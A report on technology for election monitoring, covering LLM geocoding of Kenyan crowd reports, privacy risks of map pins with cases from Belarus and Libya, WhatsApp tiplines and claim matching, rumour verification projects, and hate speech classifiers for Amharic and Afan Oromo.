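| Mixtral 8x7B | 36.4 | 41.1 | 22.5 |

More than half of the pins Llama and GPT-4o placed were over 161 km from the correct location. Mixtral, the weakest of the three at reading names, left more reports without a pin but made about half as many bad pins. This is better for a public map of violence, because a report without a pin can still be sent to a person to locate.

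The models may not have caused all of these errors. The filter that chose the 2,681 reports counted "Kenya" as a place name, so a few of them may contain nothing more precise. The volunteers' coordinates, which the study treated as correct, were probably sometimes wrong too. But the main obstacle was OpenStreetMap, which had no entry for many buildings, including Changamwe Social Hall, a name GPT-4o had read correctly. Even when the researchers looked up the volunteers' place names, they got coordinates for only 54% of them. Today's models read place names better than 2024 models did, but they would still need a fuller list of Kenyan schools, halls and villages.

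### "Armed youths gathering"

Suppose someone sends the accurate message "Armed youths gathering at the primary school" and names the village. The map pin is then placed on a village of the same name in another county.

The misplaced pin is a false positive in the village it marks and a false negative in the one it should have marked. Police may drive to the wrong school while people near the right one wait for help. Young men queuing to vote in the marked village may come under suspicion. Some residents there may stay at home and lose their vote, and others may arm themselves against an attack that nobody is planning. If the sender had left out the village, the default pin would have put the armed youths in central Nairobi. Most people there would probably have seen no sign of them and ignored the report, and might then have ignored the next warning too.

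If a public map correctly shows armed youths at a school, residents can avoid the school, and police or a respected elder can go there. But the youths can also see the map, learn that somebody nearby has reported them, and leave before the police arrive. Their rivals learn where to find them. If the youths have gathered to guard families who fled to the school, the map shows attackers where those families are.

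An accurate location on the map doesn't make a report true, either. Dalal's *Teaching Students to “Protect the Vote!”* describes a training exercise that used real tweets from Kenya's 2013 election and had students consider how to spot a report sent in to provoke trouble. Someone who wants a mob or the police to raid a rival's home will supply the right address, and good geocoding makes the false report more effective.

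Assume, for illustration, that 70% of such reports are true. If a model like Llama places 48% of its pins in roughly the right region, as in the larger test, the chance that a pin marks a real gathering in the right region is about a third. That is below even the 50% threshold that the cost rule gives when a false public alarm is no worse than missing a true one. If a person checks the place and gets it right 95% of the time, the chance rises to about 67%. Some monitors might consider that enough for a public warning, but it is still below the 80% suggested earlier for giving someone's name to the police. Far less certainty would justify a phone call to a trusted person in the village, which would settle both whether the report is true and where the event happened.

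### Can the location of an event identify a person?

Mondini and colleagues published their dataset and argued that doing so would not endanger anyone. The reports were already public, the team had removed names and phone numbers, and the coordinates show where the event took place rather than where the reporter was. Researchers who want the full dataset must also sign an agreement not to misuse it.

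The point about coordinates is the weakest, because a witness is usually at the event. Ushahidi's instructions to the public in 2022 asked for "Your Location", with the name of the polling station as an example. The researchers quote one complaint about "50 votes for Baba getting lost in my station" (Baba is a nickname for Raila Odinga). If the votes went missing during the count, only the officials, party agents and observers in the room could have seen it, perhaps one or two dozen people, so a pin on that station would leave the officials with a short list of suspects.

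Ushahidi's *Security for deployment admins* gives a similar warning to people who run its software. In a city with surveillance cameras, for example, somebody with access to the footage could use a report's location and date to find out who sent it.

The coordinates also may not always show where the event happened. The researchers found reports to which volunteers had added a location that the title and text do not mention. The volunteers may have found it in a link or a photograph, but if they took it from the sender's profile, the coordinates show where the sender lives.

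Removing names doesn't help much when a place and a job identify someone. Another published example reports that one of three polling stations at a named school had been closed since 1 p.m. because of a faulty voter-identification kit. Each station has one presiding officer, whom local voters can easily identify, and an angry crowd may blame that officer instead of the machine. The location of a rural homestead identifies a whole family, who may be the accused, the victims or the only neighbours close enough to have seen anything. Three of the 2022 reports were tagged as sexual and gender-based violence, and a map pin on a survivor's home could reveal her identity to the whole village.

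Mapping reports can expose people even when the data was already public. Few people may have seen a given tweet before Uchaguzi made it a searchable point on a map, and text messages were private until Uchaguzi published them. UNHCR's *Using GPS points in your SENS modules* (2025), guidance for nutrition surveys among refugees, treats a GPS point as personal information because someone could cross-check it against another dataset. UNHCR requires survey teams to ask for consent to record the point separately from consent to the interview. People whose tweets Uchaguzi collected by hashtag were not given this choice, nor was anyone accused in those tweets. The agreement that researchers sign does not bind readers of the public map.

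The argument holds for most of the dataset. Two thirds of the reports are opinions, which describe no event, and the researchers published the data two years after the vote, when few people would still have wanted revenge over something like a late ballot box. The argument is much less convincing for the few hundred reports about security, and for a live map during an election.

The checks volunteers made before publishing had a related gap. The questions in Ushahidi's *Privacy and Security Guidelines* cover whether a post would endanger the person who sent it and whether a delay would make that person safer, but not whether the post would endanger the people accused in it or others who live at the place it marks.

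### Has a public map hurt anyone?

No published account traces an attack, an arrest or an act of revenge to a map pin on Uchaguzi or Uzabe. An earlier case study, quoted in Ushahidi's guidelines, found that retribution for sharing information "was not a major issue" in the Kenyan project. That finding is mildly reassuring about the people who sent reports, but it does not cover the people they reported. Such harm would also be hard to detect, because attackers seldom explain how they chose a house. Even if someone had followed up all 302 security reports from 2022 and found no harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as one in a hundred.

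The clearest evidence that published addresses affect people comes from Belarus, where activists set out to expose individuals. Police violently broke up protests after the disputed presidential election of August 2020. In September a leaked list gave the names, birth dates, units and ranks of 1,003 officers, according to the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL, and the interior ministry threatened to prosecute those responsible. NEXTA, an opposition channel on the messaging app Telegram, asked readers for more personal details about those listed. The channel also published the addresses and phone numbers of seven officers from Almaz, a special unit it blamed for a protester's death, according to Euromaidan Press' *Belarus hacktivists dox riot police after mass detentions of Women's March participants*.

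Software allowed the campaign to include officers of OMON, the riot police, who covered their faces. *Belarus IT specialists develop software to identify OMON officers wearing masks* (Aris, 2020) describes a program built in Los Angeles whose matches went onto public blacklists with names, addresses and phone numbers. A mask hides much of what a face-matching program needs, and each wrong match would have put an uninvolved person's address on a blacklist.

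A later project, the "Black Map of the Punishers", showed where alleged "punishers and informers" lived. In a Telegram message reposted in Hoaxlines' *Cyberpartisans (Belarus) publish “Black Map of the Punishers”*, the campaigners celebrated that some of these people had left their homes under public pressure. They may have exaggerated. If the claim is true, the map drove people from their homes without a trial. Some were on it for allegedly reporting their neighbours, which election platforms also ask citizens to do.

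The exposure may also have made the police harder to hold to account. Riot police in Brest took off their name tags on 20 September, probably because of NEXTA's campaign, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Belarus Warning Update*.

Election monitors do not share the Belarusian activists' aim, but readers can use a pin on a map in ways its publisher never intended. Even without a map, a post can expose someone to attack. In Ethiopia, gunmen killed a professor after Facebook posts revealed where he lived. Meta told its Oversight Board, which reviews its content decisions, that publishing private addresses "can create a risk to residents' safety", but that journalists and activists sometimes need the same information, according to the board's *Policy Advisory Opinion 2021-01*.

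### Libya's two maps

In March 2011, as protests in Libya turned into civil war, the UN's humanitarian office (OCHA) asked a volunteer network, the Standby Task Force, to map events there. The network had 166 trained volunteers and began on 1 March, according to iRevolutions' *Crisis Mapping Libya*. The volunteers built the map with Ushahidi's software and ran it as two sites, a full version that they and approved UN staff could open with a password and a public version that followed on 6 March.

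Standby Task Force and UN OCHA's *Security Concerns for Libya Crisis Map* (2011) sets out the map's security rules. The public site showed only the title and location of each report, while the text and the link to the source stayed on a private site. Volunteers had to keep names out of titles. For aid operations reported through official channels, the pin marked the town rather than the building. People inside Libya were to send reports through an encrypted email service, not by text message.

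The rules had two weak points. First, if an aid operation had already appeared on Twitter or in the news, the public map showed it at whatever location the original post gave. Second, people in Libya were advised to summarise their whole report in the email's subject line, which became the public title. A witness who followed this advice could have made sensitive details public.

The greater worry was military use. Stottlemyre (2013), in *Did Libyan crisis mapping create usable military intelligence?*, found that as a no-fly zone approached, contributors began adding information that met the US military's minimum standard for tactical intelligence. Some Twitter users openly wanted to give NATO coordinates to bomb. A NATO official said the alliance drew on every source it could get, including Twitter, but there is no public record of how far commanders used the crisis maps. Nobody has shown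 that a pin on a map led to a strike, so Libya was at most a plausible near miss. The risk still alarmed people in the field. The Global Brief magazine article *Crisis Mapping Needs an Ethical Compass* (2012) called for professional standards and warned that mappers could unknowingly get civilians hurt or killed. Searle and Wynn-Pope (2012), in *Crisis Mapping, Humanitarian Principles and the application of Protection Standards*, record that crisis mappers and aid agencies had already met in Geneva in November 2011 to discuss how protection standards should apply to their work.

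### Ways to protect a location

Monitors can blur a location, delay it, restrict it or leave it out. Each option protects somebody at the expense of somebody else.

| Measure | What it hides from the public | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Coarser location | The building or homestead | Responders who have only the public map |
| Delay | That the event is happening now | Residents, who get no warning |
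| Restricted access | Some or all of the report | Residents, and anyone checking whether officials acted |
| No location | The place | Everyone who might have helped or verified |

Blurring a location works only if the blurred area is large enough. Ushahidi's software has a setting called "Hide exact location information", which shows the public a position accurate to 0.1 km, according to Ushahidi's *3.3 Surveys*. It is unclear whether Uchaguzi used it in 2022. A square 100 metres across holds about 60 people in Nairobi but fewer than one at Kenya's average population density, so in the countryside the setting would still point to a single homestead.

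The Demographic and Health Surveys, which interview households in many countries, go much further. They shift each point at random by up to 2 km in towns and 5 km in rural areas, according to a summary by Pedro, a user of the data, on the programme's forum. At Kenya's average population density, a circle with a radius of 5 km holds over 6,000 people. Random shifting suits surveys because nobody acts on a single point, but on a map of violence it could move a report of "armed youths gathering" to an uninvolved village. Shading the whole ward or county avoids this because it doesn't suggest more precision than there is.

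MEASURE Evaluation, a programme that advises on health data, recommends using larger map symbols and a coarser scale, and making separate maps for internal use and for publication. Larger symbols protect people on a printed map but do little on a website where readers can zoom in. None of these measures helps if the text under a pin names the place, such as a school.

Delaying publication doesn't affect responders if they get the report at once, but it leaves residents without a warning, and they may be the only people close enough to act on it. A complaint about a late ballot box loses almost no value if it is published after the staff have gone home, while a report of a roadblock or an armed gang loses most of its value after several hours. Ushahidi's software can also show only the date of a report and hide the hour, though Ushahidi's own example of the surveillance cameras suggests that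 a date is sometimes enough to find the sender.

Restricting access lets people who need an event's exact location see it without making it public. The Libyan experience suggests that most of the benefit came from the private side of the project, though the evidence is thin. According to Standby Task Force's *Libya Crisis Map Deployment Report*, the OCHA staff closest to the project valued the live map, while others at the UN doubted that anyone had shown that such maps were useful. Some of them praised how fast the volunteers gathered information at the start, which did not depend on a public site.

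But restricting access to reports does not protect people from those who have access. Dalal notes that Uchaguzi's 2013 system was set up to pass reports to the local police, among others. Three of the 2022 reports were tagged "Police brutality", and in such cases it may be especially important to keep the location from the police. Reports can also leak before they reach the database. Ushahidi advises against relying on text messages or USSD menus where secrecy matters, because many governments can intercept them, and Uchaguzi accepted both in 2022. The Libya team refused text messages to avoid this risk. In rural Kenya, that would prevent people without smartphones from reporting, and they may live in the places that monitors hear from least.

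Leaving out the location best protects the people at the scene, but it also makes them hardest to reach. Monitors can still publish a count for each county, which shows journalists and observers the regional pattern without marking anyone's home. When monitors don't know where an event happened, leaving out the location removes no information. Uchaguzi could have listed such reports beside the map instead of pinning them to central Nairobi.

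## WhatsApp tiplines: matching election rumours to fact-checks

People choose what to report to Uchaguzi, and many election rumours never reach it because they pass between relatives and friends on WhatsApp. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the sender and the recipients can read them. Classifiers therefore cannot scan the text in transit, and outside monitors cannot collect it.

Fact-checkers get round this by asking users to send them the messages. A *tipline* is a WhatsApp number to which anyone can forward a suspicious message. Software compares the message with claims that fact-checkers have already examined. If there is a match, the sender gets the existing verdict at once. Otherwise the message waits for a person to review it.

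### India's 2019 tipline

The Indian media company PROTO ran a tipline called Checkpoint around the general election of April and May 2019, using software from the technology non-profit Meedan. PROTO advertised the tipline's number in the press and promised to reply to only some messages. People sent 157,995 messages between March and June, about 1,300 a day. Removing exact duplicates left 37,823 texts, 34,655 images and 10,198 links.

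Kazemi, Garimella and colleagues (2021), several of whom worked at Meedan, tested how well tips sent to a WhatsApp tipline reflected what was circulating in *Tiplines to Combat Misinformation on Encrypted Platforms*. They could not read private chats, so they compared the tips with messages from over 5,000 public WhatsApp groups that discussed politics. Of the images shared at least 100 times in those groups, 67% had also reached the tipline. The figure for text messages was 23%, while only 10% of the popular texts matched anything that Indian fact-checkers had covered.

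Tips often came early. About half of the images found in both the tipline and the groups appeared in the groups first, but among the most shared tenth of images, about 80% reached the tipline first. Overall, 39% of image shares and 32% of text shares in the groups came after somebody had sent the item to the tipline. Kazemi and colleagues count these as shares that fact-checking could have prevented, but preventing all of them would have required an instant verdict and a way to stop the item on every phone.

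The comparison also gives little information about small private chats. Three quarters of the tipline's image groups matched nothing in the public ones, so nobody knows how far those images had spread.

The most common election claim was wrong advice that voters missing from the roll could demand a "challenge vote". People submitted it 2,121 times, in 213 wordings and five languages. One of the three most common images was an old government circular, which people shared as evidence of a terrorist plot against the election.

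### How the software finds a match

A search for identical words would miss most of those 213 wordings. The software therefore turns each message into an *embedding*, a list of hundreds of numbers that represents its meaning. Messages with similar meanings should get similar embeddings, even in different languages.

Kazemi, Gaffney and colleagues (2021), in *Claim Matching Beyond English to Scale Global Fact-Checking*, built such a model for English, Hindi, Bengali, Malayalam and Tamil. They took a good English model as the "teacher" and trained a multilingual "student" to imitate it. For an English sentence *s* and its translation *t*, training made this quantity as small as possible:

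(T(*s*) − S(*s*))² + (T(*s*) − S(*t*))²

T and S are the teacher's and student's vectors. The first term moves the student's vector for the English sentence towards the teacher's, and the second moves the student's vector for the translation towards the same point.

The software then compares the new vector with those of earlier messages, using cosine similarity:

similarity(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

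The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results, and the bottom line multiplies their lengths. With lists of only two numbers, (3, 4) has a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, to (4, 3) and 15/25, or 0.6, to (5, 0).

Meedan's system automatically groups texts whose similarity is above 0.95. It sends less similar possible matches to a fact-checker, who confirms or rejects them. The sender receives the group's fact-check immediately if one exists, or later if fact-checkers publish one. The system matches images in a similar way, using a digital fingerprint that changes little when somebody resizes or re-saves a picture.

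In the 2019 study, each new message joined the group of the earlier message it most resembled. If message B resembles A, and C resembles B, then C can receive the verdict on A even though A and C make different claims. This was rare. A journalist checked three messages from each of 559 groups, and in 98% of the groups all three made the same claim.

### Accuracy in five languages

The researchers measured accuracy against native speakers' judgements of whether pairs of messages made the same claim. They then found the similarity threshold that gave the best F1 score in each language.

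| Language | Pairs judged | Share that matched | Best F1 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 398 | 15% | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Hindi | 399 | 21% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Malayalam | 604 | 7% | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Bengali | 644 | 6% | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| Tamil | 298 | 11% | 0.57 | 0.96 |

The Tamil score is very rough because it is based on only about 33 matching pairs. A single cut-off of 0.95 is far stricter than necessary for English and slightly looser than the best value for Tamil, the language with the most errors.

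Of the 89 errors the researchers examined, 65 were missed matches and 24 were wrong matches. In 16 of the wrong matches, the two messages shared some claims but not others, which annotators labelled "somewhat similar". They gave the same label to a pair of messages about troops in Mumbai. One warned of a curfew lasting up to two weeks and the other of a ten-day military lockdown in Mumbai and Pune, so a fact-check of one would only partly answer the other.

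A live system faces a harder problem than the test because it compares each message with every stored claim, and almost none of them match. If there are 10,000 stored claims and the software wrongly matches only one unrelated pair in 10,000, messages will still get one wrong match on average. When a rumour has already been fact-checked, the right fact-check will usually score higher than the wrong one. But any match for a new rumour is an error because there is no right fact-check to find, and this is the case for most fresh warnings of violence.

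Even a good Tamil matcher is of little use if nobody has checked the claim in any language. *Lost in translation* (2023) notes that there was no central store of the world's fact-checks, and that more fact-checkers worked in English than in other languages.

### What newer language models change

Large language models are much better than embeddings at judging whether one fact-check would settle two messages. Embeddings can confuse "Don't believe this FAKE picture of PM Modi" with the same sentence about the cricketer Virat Kohli, but a current language model can easily tell these claims apart. Comparing every tip with every stored claim this way would be slow and expensive, so a sensible system would use embeddings to find a shortlist and a language model to choose from it.

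The scores from 2021 therefore understate what software can do now, though it is harder to say by how much in Tamil or Bengali. *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections* (Shahi and Hale, 2025) still used the 2021 model to group messages. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 215 papers and found gaps in detection across languages and in real time, but its coverage ends in 2024, before the current models appeared.

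The same technology also helps people who spread rumours. Xiong and colleagues point out that attackers can reword a message with little effort, while defenders must work to verify each claim and have to worry about false positives. Better matching should recognise reworded rumours, but it can't speed up the first fact-check.

### A rumour may be true

The wording of a rumour does not show whether it is true, whereas a call to burn down a neighbourhood is incitement regardless of what happens next.

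People send true claims to tiplines as well as false ones. Shahi and Hale studied 580 text claims that Indians sent to fact-checkers around the state elections of 2021, during a severe wave of COVID-19. Fact-checkers reached no verdict on 384 of them (66%), usually because the message was out of scope or lacked evidence. Of the other 196, 105 were false, 33 partly false and 58 true. Assuming all 196 were false would have been wrong about 30% of the time. One of the true claims was that the state of Madhya Pradesh was about to impose a two-day lockdown.

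The right answer to a rumour can also change quickly. In the summer of 2015, people in Kenya's Tana Delta began to report that a fisherman was missing and might have been murdered. The rumour crossed the delta in five days, and by then searchers had found his body, with signs of a violent death. Labelling the rumour "unconfirmed" would have been correct on the first day but not on the fifth, and labelling it "false" would have been wrong throughout.

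### How an answer can do harm

The most dangerous error is to mark a true warning as false. Suppose on Monday a fact-checker correctly marks as false a message saying that a gang is coming to a village. On Thursday a villager forwards a message with the same wording to the tipline, and this time the gang is on its way. The similarity between the messages is 1, which passes any threshold, so the tipline sends the villager Monday's "false" verdict within seconds. A better matching model would make the same mistake, because the two texts are identical.

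If wrongly dismissing a true warning is 20 times as bad as making somebody wait for a human reply, the software needs to be at least 20/(20 + 1), or about 95%, certain before it automatically replies "false". If the software picks the right fact-check 97% of the time and the old verdict still holds 90% of the time, it can be only about 87% certain. Claims about voting rules, like the "challenge vote", suit automatic replies because the rules rarely change during a campaign. Claims that an attack is imminent should go to a person, and any stored verdict on them should expire within hours.

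A reply can also spread the rumour it denies. A private answer to someone who has already heard the claim is less risky than a public post, but people forward answers too, and a denial that repeats an accusation against a named poll worker may show that name to new readers. This is one reason fact-checkers often ignore claims that few people have seen.

Finally, an answer may come too late. In the 2021 elections, fact-checkers took 2.92 days on average to publish a verdict on a new claim, and 94% of verdicts came within four days. The average was 2.15 days for English claims and 3.2 days for Telugu ones. In 2019, a typical claim received half of its submissions within about five hours. If the pattern was similar in 2021, most people who asked about a rumour did so before fact-checkers had published a verdict. A three-day delay is acceptable for a rumour about petrol prices, but it makes the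 verdict useless if the rumour is about something happening that night.

Long queues may also delay a reply to someone in danger. One of the 2021 messages translates as "Somebody please talk to me, the matter is serious." Fact-checkers correctly marked it out of scope, since it contained no claim to check, but the record doesn't show whether the sender was in danger.

### Una Hakika: checking before answering

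Massacres between the Orma, who are mostly herders, and the Pokomo, who are mostly farmers, killed an estimated 170 people in Kenya's Tana Delta from August 2012 to January 2013. Rumours had fed the fear. One, reported by the German broadcaster DW, was that a Pokomo man posing as a health worker had injected Orma children with poison. In October 2013 the Sentinel Project, a Canadian organisation, and iHub, which also ran Umati, launched Una Hakika ("Are you sure?"), a free phone service whose small team put local checking first.

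*Una Hakika* (Boyd, Green and colleagues, 2015), the project's own report, describes how the project worked. Residents sent in rumours by text message or phone call, or told one of 200 trained volunteers. Staff ranked each rumour by its relevance to violence. Before replying, they asked people likely to know, such as the police, other organisations or residents of the place concerned, and used more than one source where they could. People made the judgements, using software to keep track of the rumours.

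The team also planned for replies that could cause harm. If people in village A reported that somebody had attacked village B, the reply went only to subscribers in village A, because those in village C might never have heard the rumour and some could remember the attack and forget the denial. If an inflammatory rumour turned out to be true, staff could delay the reply briefly while they consulted local leaders, and they added context. For example, a distant village might have heard of a battle between ethnic groups when two people had fought over something personal.

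Some reports were attempts to use the authorities against a neighbour. In June 2014 people in Ngao, a Pokomo village, said that tyre tracks came from trucks taking weapons to Kipao, a rival Orma village, although nobody had seen the trucks. In March 2015 reports of strangers planting bombs near Ngao led to a new police camp nearby, and a report from Kipao then accused the government of siding with Ngao. Staff still investigated such reports because they could be true.

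Militants attacked Gamba police station in July 2014 and killed 11 people. Residents reported the attack to Una Hakika several hours before they told the authorities, and its staff alerted the security forces. A system that matched those messages to earlier false alarms about militants might have replied that the attack was a false rumour.

Local checking is slow to expand. Una Hakika carried out 369 investigations for 1,591 subscribers in 24 months, about one every two days, whereas Checkpoint received more than 369 messages in an average morning.

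The evaluation is encouraging but weak. The team surveyed the same 12 villages near the start and in September 2015. By the second survey, residents said that news from neighbouring villages and the county reached them three to four days sooner, and more said they tried to verify doubtful information. But there were no comparison villages, and many respondents had volunteered at meetings that chiefs called. Boyd and colleagues warn against concluding that the service caused these changes. The massacres had ended before the service began, after the government sent in a large security force, and clashes over land continued in 2015. In a separate text-message survey of subscribers, only 28% of those surveyed answered. They gave the service 8.5 out of 10 for preventing rumours and 7.4, its lowest score, for neutrality.

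### iVerify: the same tool in many elections

The UN Development Programme (UNDP) developed its iVerify software with the European Union. According to UNDP's *AI-powered fact-checking tool iVerify, piloted during Zambia election, shows global promise*, the software takes in tips by WhatsApp, text message or website, and originally also collected posts through CrowdTangle, a Meta tool for tracking public content. Meta closed CrowdTangle in August 2024, which removed that automated source. Local fact-checkers decide whether each claim is true, half-true, unproven, misleading, false or toxic. Other organisations can copy the model, and the Institute of Business Administration in Karachi launched a Pakistani version before the February 2024 election, according to Dawn's *UNDP-accredited fact-checking platform launched ahead of general elections*.

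Tsetsura and Adesina (2026), in *Comparing Fact-checking Efforts across Five Countries in Sub-Saharan Africa*, collected 1,093 iVerify articles published up to March 2025.

| Country | First article | National election | Articles | Most common verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zambia | 20 July 2021 | 12 August 2021 | 262 | False |
| Liberia | 14 March 2023 | 10 October 2023 | 109 | Misleading |
| Sierra Leone | 27 March 2023 | 24 June 2023 | 391 | True |
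| Nigeria | 31 October 2023 | 25 February 2023 | 107 | False |
| DR Congo | 19 December 2023 | 20 December 2023 | 224 | True |

The Congolese site opened the day before the vote and the Nigerian one eight months after it. Drawing on Kenya's 2022 election, UNDP (2023) recommends starting six to nine months before the vote, and only Liberia's site did so. Zambia's platform had 13 finished fact-checks on 4 August 2021, eight days before the vote, according to UNICC, the UN's computing centre. "True" was the most common verdict in two of the five countries, another sign that treating forwarded claims as false by default would be risky.

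In Liberia, a UNDP adviser told News Public Trust that social media posts came down after the local partner flagged them as false. The adviser did not say how many, and it is unclear whether anyone checked that the removed posts were false.

For Zambia's 2026 election, UNDP (2026) and the Panos Institute Southern Africa relaunched the service in February, six months before the vote. It exposed a fabricated arrest video about the electoral commission, among other falsehoods. But RNW Media's *When the Fakes Borrow the Trust* argues that fact-checking there still worked almost entirely on the open web, while rumours on WhatsApp came from people whom users already trusted, such as cousins, workmates and church groups. A tipline receives those rumours only if someone in the chat doubts them and forwards the message.

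Nobody has published a measure of how often iVerify's verdicts were right or whether they reduced violence. Tsetsura and Adesina analysed what fact-checkers published but did not assess whether it was correct. In its framework from Kenya, UNDP proposes to count stories, shares and media mentions and to record how long each check takes, but not to count verdicts that later proved wrong. An independent team could cheaply fill part of this gap by re-checking a random sample of verdicts a month after each vote, starting with any warnings of violence that were rated false.

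## Hate speech detection in Amharic, Afan Oromo and other African languages

Hate speech classifiers show a gap between languages similar to that of the 2021 tipline software, which matched English rumours far better than Tamil ones. Ethiopia is one of the places where this gap matters most. Its two most widely spoken languages are Amharic, the working language of the federal government, and Afan Oromo, which has the most first-language speakers. During the Tigray war of 2020 to 2022, journalists and civil society groups documented incitement in both languages that platforms had left online.

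### Three classifiers and 838 posts

Chala collected 951 public posts from Facebook, X and TikTok, written between 2020 and 2025 by political activists, influencers and ordinary users. Two coders independently labelled each post as hate, counterspeech or neutral. Chala then dropped the posts that did not fit a yes-or-no decision, leaving 470 in Amharic and 368 in Afan Oromo. Of these 838 posts, 597 (71%) were hateful.

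Chala then tested three classifiers on them. Perspective API is a Google service that scores text for toxicity. AfroXLMR is a language model adapted to African languages. It needs further training to detect hate, so Chala fine-tuned it on the Amharic tweets from *AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2025), which published labelled tweets in 15 African languages. Amharic mBERT is an existing hate classifier for Amharic alone.

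| Classifier | Language | Hateful posts caught | Harmless posts wrongly flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API, on English translations | Amharic | 11% | 0% | 0.20 |
| Perspective API, on English translations | Afan Oromo | 9% | 0% | 0.16 |
| AfroXLMR | Amharic | 64% | 14% | 0.75 |
| AfroXLMR | Afan Oromo | 17% | 3% | 0.29 |
| Amharic mBERT | Amharic | 56% | 21% | 0.68 |
| Flagging every post | Amharic | 100% | 100% | 0.83 |

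(The last row and the wrong-flag rates follow from Chala's counts.)

Perspective API rejected every post in its original language, so Chala gave it English translations made by people. It scored 687 of them and flagged 52 of the 502 hateful ones, with no false positives. A lower cut-off would probably have caught more. But the test favoured the API by using human translations, which are impractical for screening because the translator has to read every post. Machine translation is the practical alternative, but one of Chala's interviewees showed that Facebook's automatic translation of an Afan Oromo post was nearly unintelligible and confused who had attacked whom. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day in any language, a little over seven months before Kenya votes again.

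AfroXLMR caught only 45 of the 266 hateful posts in Afan Oromo. According to a note under Chala's results, the model had trained only on the Amharic part of AfriHate. The dataset also has 3,517 Oromo training tweets, slightly more than the 3,467 in Amharic, although Chala attributes the poor result to it having none. The score of 0.29 therefore shows how little a model learns about Oromo from Amharic, which has a different script. When Muhammad and colleagues trained a similar model on the Oromo tweets as well, its F1 on hateful Oromo tweets was 0.80 in their own test. It would probably do worse on Chala's posts, but much better than 0.29. Monitors lack a finished model trained on the Oromo data that they can download and run.

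Amharic mBERT performed much worse on posts from outside its training dataset. Its reported F1 was 0.92, a figure that apparently comes from *Amharic Hate Speech Detection using Fine-tuned mBERT*, a page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face that mentions a dataset of 30,000 rows. On Chala's posts its F1 was 0.68, and it missed 147 of the 331 hateful ones. Test examples from the same dataset as the training examples usually share their topics, slang and labellers' habits, while posts from a later crisis share much less.

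### What a sample of mostly hateful posts can show

In the audit, 70% of the Amharic posts were hateful, so a program that flagged every Amharic post would have had 100% recall, 70% precision and an F1 of 0.83, higher than any of the real classifiers. F1 is therefore a poor guide to which tool is best on this sample, and the two percentages in the middle of the table are more useful.

Chala concludes that missed hate speech is the dominant error. In the sample, AfroXLMR missed 119 of 331 hateful Amharic posts (36%) and wrongly flagged 20 of 139 harmless ones (14%). The rates support Chala's conclusion, though less strongly than the counts. But if only 1% of posts were hateful, as might be the case in an ordinary stream, the same error rates would produce about 40 false alarms for every missed post. The two errors would be equally common if about 29% of posts were hateful, so misses would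 outnumber false alarms in a comment thread where hate speech is very common, but not on a platform as a whole.

Whether missed posts matter more than wrongly flagged ones depends on what happens after a post is flagged. Under the cost rule, this classifier's flags were worth a reviewer's time but far too unreliable to pass to the police. Chala's conclusion therefore supports sending more posts to reviewers but not removing posts automatically.

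Recall depends on which hateful posts a researcher selects, not on their share of the sample. Chala chose accounts and events deliberately and masked explicit slurs for ethical reasons, which hid a classifier's strongest clue. Chala thinks the masking probably lowered recall. It may also have hidden some false alarms, since people who reply to hate speech often quote the slur.

Other choices made the test easier. The audit excluded posts that did not fit the yes-or-no decision, and the two coders agreed almost perfectly on the labels, with a kappa of 0.971. *Exploring Amharic Hate Speech Data Collection and Classification Approaches*, by Ayele, Yimam and colleagues, reports a kappa of 0.48 between two native speakers who labelled 15,100 Amharic tweets. Chala's posts were presumably much clearer cases than those a monitor usually sees. It is hard to tell which of these effects is larger, so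 64% is a rough figure. The gap between 64% in Amharic and 17% in Afan Oromo is too wide for any of them to explain.

Chala read the policies and transparency reports of Meta, X and TikTok and found no error rates for Ethiopian languages, no comparison with English and no count of reviewers who read those languages. X published no global transparency report between the one for late 2021 and the one released in September 2024.

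Detection failures can also hurt people outside elections. Chala describes an Ethiopian woman who posted in Afan Oromo and died by suicide in 2026. Automated systems at TikTok and Meta had not flagged her last posts or the harassment against her, which broke TikTok's rules.

### Answers to hate that look like hate

The local models made few false alarms, but most were on counterspeech, meaning posts that answer hate. Counterspeech accounted for 17 of AfroXLMR's 20 false positives in Amharic and 20 of mBERT's 29. Chala adds that mBERT flagged 56% of the hate and almost as large a share of the counterspeech, so the Amharic sample must have held roughly 40 counterspeech posts and 100 neutral ones. On that estimate, AfroXLMR wrongly flagged about four in ten counterspeech posts but only 3 in 100 neutral ones.

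An average false alarm rate of 14% does not show this difference. Henok, a counter-speaker on TikTok, told Chala that moderation there picks up risky words but misses why somebody posted them, and that appeals usually bring a generic answer or none. Some interviewees now paraphrase hateful posts instead of quoting them, which protects their accounts but may leave readers unable to recognise the original message. In Kenya in 2013, Twitter users shamed people into deleting hateful posts by publicly ridiculing them, and a classifier like these might well have flagged the ridicule too.

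Language models make the same mistake even in English, which they are best equipped to handle. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* (Patel, Mehta and Blackburn, 2025) tested eight open models on 11,315 tweets, 17% of them antisemitic. The models mislabelled quotations and news-style reports as antisemitic, and even flagged a typing error that had turned "likes" into a slur. Every model improved when instructed to work through a series of questions before deciding, including whether the author was promoting antisemitism or raising awareness of it. Removing that question made the results worse again. Even with the better instructions, the highest F1 score was 0.66.

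Some systems seem to treat certain words as harmful regardless of context. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a moderation tool from the French company Mistral flagged sentences that used a slur while praising the group, whereas other systems gave more weight to the overall sentiment. A monitor can test its own system by writing twenty sentences that quote local slurs in order to reject them, and counting how many are flagged.

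### Mass reporting as a weapon

Platforms also let users report posts, and in Ethiopia rival political groups use this feature against each other. Chala's 20 interviewees included people who run opposing pages, so accounts of this practice come from more than one side. "People use platform rules as weapons in political conflict," said Getachew, who works for a local civil society organisation. Some reporting campaigns target posts that break the rules, while others target posts that the group merely dislikes.

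Ranking posts by the number of reports works as long as people report independently. Ten strangers who each object to a post are much stronger evidence than one, but ten reports coordinated in a private chat are worth about as much as one report, or less. If a platform hides a post once it reaches a certain number of reports, any group of that size can silence an opponent during the crucial days of a campaign. The campaign's most popular posts are the most likely targets.

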